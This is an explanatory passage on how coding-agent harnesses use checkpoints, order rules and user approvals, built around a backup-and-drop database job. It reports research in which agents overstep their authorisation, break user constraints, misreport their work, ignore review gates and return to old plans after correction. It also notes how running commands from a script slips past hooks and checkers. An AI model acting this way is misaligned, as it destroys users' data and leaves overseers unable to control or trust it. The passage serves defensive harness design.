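Order rules can still work on a merged command if the checker recognises its parts. A checker that finds `DROP TABLE` in the combined backup-and-delete command would refuse the whole command, because the record contains no backup check or confirmation. The checker would miss the deletion if the agent ran the same commands from a script. Similarly, a Claude Code hook set to run for the file-editing tools doesn't run when a shell command rewrites a file.

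As with step gating, a restricted database account would close this gap. Only the `drop_table` tool could use an account that can drop tables, so the agent would have to drop them through that tool, which the rules cover.

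## Asking the user at checkpoints and before changing the plan

An order rule can block a deletion until the record contains the user's "yes", but it can't ensure that the user thinks before answering. In the database job, the agent backs up the database (A), checks the backup (B), gets the user's confirmation (C), drops the old table (D) and updates the documentation (E). If the user clicks "yes" at C without looking at the result of B, the agent has followed every rule, but the user may still be unable to restore the table if the backup is bad.

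### What makes a checkpoint work

A checkpoint protects the table only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | How it could fail at C |
|---|---|
| The harness really stops | The question closes on a timer and the agent goes on |
| The user sees evidence from the finished step | The agent reports "backup verified" without the row counts |
| The approval covers only what comes next | The user agrees to drop one table and the agent drops two more that look unused |
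| A correction changes what follows | The user asks to keep the table until Friday, and the agent still publishes documentation that describes it as gone |

If the user doesn't reply to a request for approval, the harness should treat that as a "no". Otherwise the user has to stop the agent in time, as Summer Yue tried to do when OpenClaw was deleting her email. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, according to SmarterArticles.

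The wording of the question decides how much the user can judge. An agent could ask at C in either of these ways:

- "The backup is verified. Continue?"
- "The restored copy of `old_orders` has 41,208 rows, and so does the original. The newest row in both is from this morning. Drop `old_orders` from the `shop` database?"

A user who reads the longer question might notice that a table nobody should be using received a row this morning. The harness should copy the figures in the question from the check's output, because an agent's summary can be wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 16,118 breakdowns from real coding sessions, and in 22.6% of them the agent misreported the state of its own work.

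Users can also state what their approval covers. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code harmless tasks, with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. The agent never went beyond the task with the statement, but did so 17.1% of the time without it. The researchers regard the 0% as a warning to benchmark designers, because an agent told the boundary in its prompt doesn't have to infer it. For users, the result is a reason to include a limit such as "this covers `old_orders` only" when approving a plan. The study tested the scope of the agent's actions, not their order, so a statement about order might have less effect.

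A checkpoint should let the user reply with a correction as well as "yes" or "no". If the user replies "keep the table until Friday", the harness should cancel the approval of the remaining steps, and the agent should show a corrected plan before it continues. Otherwise, the agent may return to the old plan, as one Codex agent did after its user had stopped it and entered new constraints.

### Where to put the pause

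Open Agent Toolkit's *Human-in-the-Loop Lifecycle (HiLL) Checkpoints* describes a workflow in which the user chooses where the agent pauses. When the agent first starts carrying out a plan, it must summarise the phases and ask whether to stop after each one, after particular ones, or only after the last. It then writes the answer into the plan file.

Suppose the database job has three phases. In p01 the agent makes and checks the backup, in p02 it drops the table, and in p03 it updates the documentation.

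| Setting | When the agent pauses | Can the user see the check before the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Every phase | After p01, p02 and p03 | Yes |
| p01 only | After the backup check | Yes |
| p02 only | After the deletion | No |
| Last phase only | After the documentation update | No |

A user who wants to guard the deletion could easily pick p02 by mistake. The agent pauses after finishing a listed phase, so the user has to list the phase before the one that contains the deletion. The planner also has to put a phase boundary between the check and the deletion. If A, B and D were all in one phase, no setting would let the user see the check before the deletion.

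Users can save "every phase" or "last phase only" as a default, and the agent then skips the question. The default typically applies to all of a user's projects. Someone might choose "last phase only" for ordinary coding, where they can review and discard the finished work, and then forget about the setting when they run a database job that deletes a table. The agent prints a line naming the setting, but the user would have to notice it before the job deleted the table.

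In the toolkit, if a chosen setting has disappeared from the plan file when the agent resumes a job, the agent should treat this as a record-keeping error and not assume a default.

In GSD, the workflow that groups plans into waves, a checkpoint is a task in the plan, so the author can put one between any two steps. There are three types. In the most common, the user checks finished work, and the template has fields for what the agent built and exactly how to test it. In another, the user chooses between options, each with pros and cons. In the least common, the user does something only a person can do, such as clicking a link in an email.

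C doesn't fully fit any of these. It is a decision, but the decision template has no field for the previous step's result, and the template for checking work has no options. The plan's author could put the row counts in the decision's "context" field.

GSD's instructions discourage checkpoints for anything a program can verify. That would sensibly leave B to a program and only C to the user. They also warn that a checkpoint after every task causes fatigue, and recommend combining several into one at the end. This works for a login page, which the user can test as a whole. The instructions also warn that a checkpoint can come too late if earlier tasks needed its result, which is the more important warning for the database job.

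Both workflows rely on instructions to make the agent pause. Unless something else blocks D, an agent could ignore those instructions, as the oh-my-pi agent ignored the review gates in its plan.

### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe.

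In an experiment, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode's classifier, the second model that reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, 6 more than the classifier alone, and let 110 through.

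Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, but the test conditions may have favoured the classifier. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but they weren't working on their own projects and had no data to lose. A developer reviewing a command for their own production database would probably take more care, though it is unclear how much more. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, since the testers had just as little at stake at the beginning.

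Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes and may have been doing different kinds of work in each.

Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. They may read plans more closely, or they may find more to disagree with in a plan, and rejecting one is a normal way to ask for changes. If they do read plans more closely, the approved order is a better record of what they want than their later approvals of individual commands, and an agent shouldn't treat approval of one command as consent to a new order.

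These figures don't cover the question at C, which falls between a plan and a permission prompt. A question that appears once, looks different from a routine prompt and contains a result might get more attention from users, but this still needs testing.

Some users stop approving each action and instead interrupt the agent when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

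Interrupting works well for a long code rewrite, which the user can stop halfway and undo. It is a poor substitute for C because an agent can drop a database table before the user finishes reading the command.

Agents also stop on their own to ask the user. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval before an action. Claude classified the reasons for stopping, and Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

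To save the user's attention, a harness could ask only before irreversible actions. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's business customers and other developers, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so the harness would ask about eight questions per thousand calls. It would have to recognise those calls, however, and a call that looks harmless can matter because of its place in the plan. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even in auto mode.

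### After the user corrects the agent

Users routinely correct coding agents. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, the most common type of user has a stable goal and corrects the agent's output in detail. Tang and colleagues cite its finding that users push back in 41% of turns and interrupt in 5%. Even so, 87.5% of the sessions received a success rating of at least 50.

Tang and colleagues combined those sessions with a larger collection, for a total of 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. A language model searched them for breakdowns that led the developer to object or correct the agent. A further pass removed almost half of the candidates because the conversation didn't support them. Two people reviewed a sample of 200 of the rest and judged 93% to be genuine.

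Agents broke an explicit constraint in 38.3% of breakdowns, more often than they caused any other problem. The share was 49.5% for command-line agents and 32.3% for agents built into code editors. Some agents marked tasks as done without the approval the developer required, even after repeated complaints. Others kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to.

In the study, 9.3% of the breakdowns had a visible resolution. Of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.5%, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. The 9.3% isn't a success rate, because the outcome of the other breakdowns is unknown and developers are more likely to report that something is still broken than to confirm that it works.

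The method also partly explains the low rate of self-correction. The researchers counted a breakdown only if the developer objected, so they would have missed any mistake that an agent fixed first. The study is good evidence that developers do much of the correcting, but it doesn't reliably show how often agents ignore a correction.

Some evidence suggests that corrections don't last. If one session in a project had a breakdown, the next had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. However, a difficult project would produce the same pattern even if the agent took every correction into account. The researchers attributed 4.3% of breakdowns to an agent losing earlier context, for example when it deleted something the developer had asked it to keep.

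Most breakdowns only wasted effort or reduced trust. In 11 cases the damage was hard to reverse, and in most of those an agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority. One agent finalised a release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's Git history and deleted unsaved work. Eleven cases are too few to estimate a rate, especially since the model's severity labels matched the experts' in only 64% of a sample. Still, the cases resemble the failure that C should prevent.

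Over the period, breakdowns became less frequent per user message, but broken constraints and false status reports made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may reward correct code more than it rewards following a developer's constraints.

### When agents exceed their authority

AuthorizationBench, the source of the finding that agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, also gives some evidence on whether asking helps (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*). Each task had an instruction, completion criteria and a list of actions that the user had not authorised but the software did not block. The agent could question a simulated user at any time. The user spoke only when asked and refused any proposal outside the agent's authority.

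In 31.8% of runs, agents asked the user something before finishing. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. After the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of overstepping were still about 40% lower when the agent had asked.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is an association. Asking may have kept agents within their authority, or some tasks may have had clearer limits that made agents both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep. A test that required a question in a random half of the runs could separate these explanations. Even among agents that asked, about one run in seven went wrong, perhaps because the agent asked about something else. At C, the agent has to ask specifically about the deletion.

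Other results suggest that users can't rely on the agent to take extra care at the dangerous step. The researchers compared 91 pairs of tasks in which the unauthorised action directly harmed safety or privacy in one task but not in the other. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it was harmful and 20.8% when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance. More reasoning didn't help overall either, as agents took unauthorised actions in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

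These tasks had a five-minute limit, and the simulated user always answered. During a long coding job, an agent has more opportunities to overstep and the user is more likely to be away. The researchers also checked only for the actions listed for each task, so they would have missed other ways an agent could exceed its authority.

*SNARE* (2026) reports a similar rate for coding agents, 19.51% across harmless tasks. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since both rates depend on how strongly the tasks tempt the agent. In one example close to the database job, the user asked only to move an old database to a new structure, and all four combinations of agent and model exposed the production credentials. A user who approved that plan would not have expected the agent to expose them.

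### Should an agent improve an approved order?

A user approves a plan before the agent has learned anything from carrying it out, so some people want the agent to adapt. If a step turns out to be pointless or very slow, following the plan wastes the user's time. An agent that overrides a poor order may also do better work, as Devstral-small probably did when it reproduced bugs before patching them. In the step-gating tests, several models gave fewer correct answers when they were held strictly to a sequence.

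The opposing view is that the user approved a sequence as well as a goal, and may have had a reason for the sequence that the plan doesn't mention. The agent can read the code, but it might not know that a colleague runs a report from the old table every Friday. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith urge similar caution when Claude considers acting on its own, because it often has limited context, may not know what legitimate reasons explain something odd, and can't always check or consult anyone first. Their example is an agent that discovers a fraud, but an agent that finds a step in a surprising place may lack context in the same way.

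Much depends on whether the agent makes the change silently, reports it afterwards or proposes it first. The table applies this distinction to four possible changes to the database plan.

| Change and reason | Made silently | Reported afterwards | Proposed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the documentation while a long restore runs | The user may not know that the page is ahead of the database | The user can correct the page | The user answers a question of little value |
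| Check only the size of the backup file, because a full restore takes an hour | The user believes that the agent tested the backup | Too late if the table is gone | The user can choose to wait |
| Move a program off the old table before D, because it still reads from it | The user has a changed program and no idea why | The user can review the change, and perhaps undo it | The user can decide whether to keep the program at all |
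| Drop the table before the backup, because the disk is too full for both | The rows are lost | The rows are lost | The user can refuse and free some space elsewhere |

The agent has the strongest reason to adapt in the case of the program that still reads the old table, because the original plan would break that program. That is a reason to change the plan, but the agent can still get the user's agreement first. The full disk is also a real problem, and an agent that cared only about finishing the job could find a plausible reason to destroy the data.

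A silent change is the worst choice in every row because the user keeps relying on a plan the agent is no longer following. Even the early documentation update can mislead if the backup then fails its check and the user keeps the table. Reporting that change afterwards is enough because a page is easy to correct, but a later report isn't enough when the agent weakens a check or does something permanent.

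An agent that finds a bad backup doesn't need permission to stop.

A rough calculation can show when a question is worth the interruption. Let p be the chance that the user would object to the change, L the cost if the agent makes it anyway, and c the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile if:

p × L > c

Suppose a question takes the user 5 minutes to answer. If undoing the early documentation update takes 10 minutes, the agent should ask only if the chance of an objection is above 50%. If rebuilding the lost table would take 200 hours, or 12,000 minutes, it should ask whenever the chance is above 1 in 2,400.

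This assumes that the user reads the question. If users caught a bad proposal only 13.6% of the time, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 326. Asking would still be worthwhile for almost any change that puts the table at risk. An agent can't estimate p precisely, but with a threshold that low it rarely needs to. Every unnecessary question also makes the user less likely to read the next one, which the formula leaves out.

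When an agent proposes a change to the plan, it should name the step that would change, the reason, and any protection the user would lose. If the user agrees to a shorter backup check, the agent still needs the confirmation at C.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's description of how its models should behave, treats acting on a misunderstanding as a risk for agents. It says the model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The model should also control side effects and stay within bounds, to limit the impact of execution mistakes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) adds that the company expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world effects.

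Under these rules, the agent should ask before D unless it already has a clear answer, because the deletion depends heavily on the assumption that the backup is good. Moving E is closer to filling in a missing detail. The rules are less clear about a step whose position looks arbitrary to the agent but matters to the user.

Askell and Carlsmith write that if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. It should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. This suggests that an agent working from an approved plan should propose a better order and keep the old one if the user says no. They also hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what a user requested, which counts against changing the plan without telling the user.

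Anthropic lists checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks among the faults it wants Claude to avoid. But it also doesn't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user asks. Dropping the only copy of a company's orders might count as severe, while dropping one old table with a tested backup hardly would.

These documents describe what the companies want, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match this. In AuthorizationBench, Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user before finishing in 45.6% of runs, more than any other model, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 8.3%.

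Askell and Carlsmith advise Claude to raise concerns before it starts a task, because abandoning work halfway can do more harm than finishing it or never beginning. They compare this to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop partway through. An agent can point out a missing backup check before it starts, but it can't raise a concern about a check's result until it has run the check. The job is half done by then, but the database is still intact at C, so the agent can stop there without causing harm.
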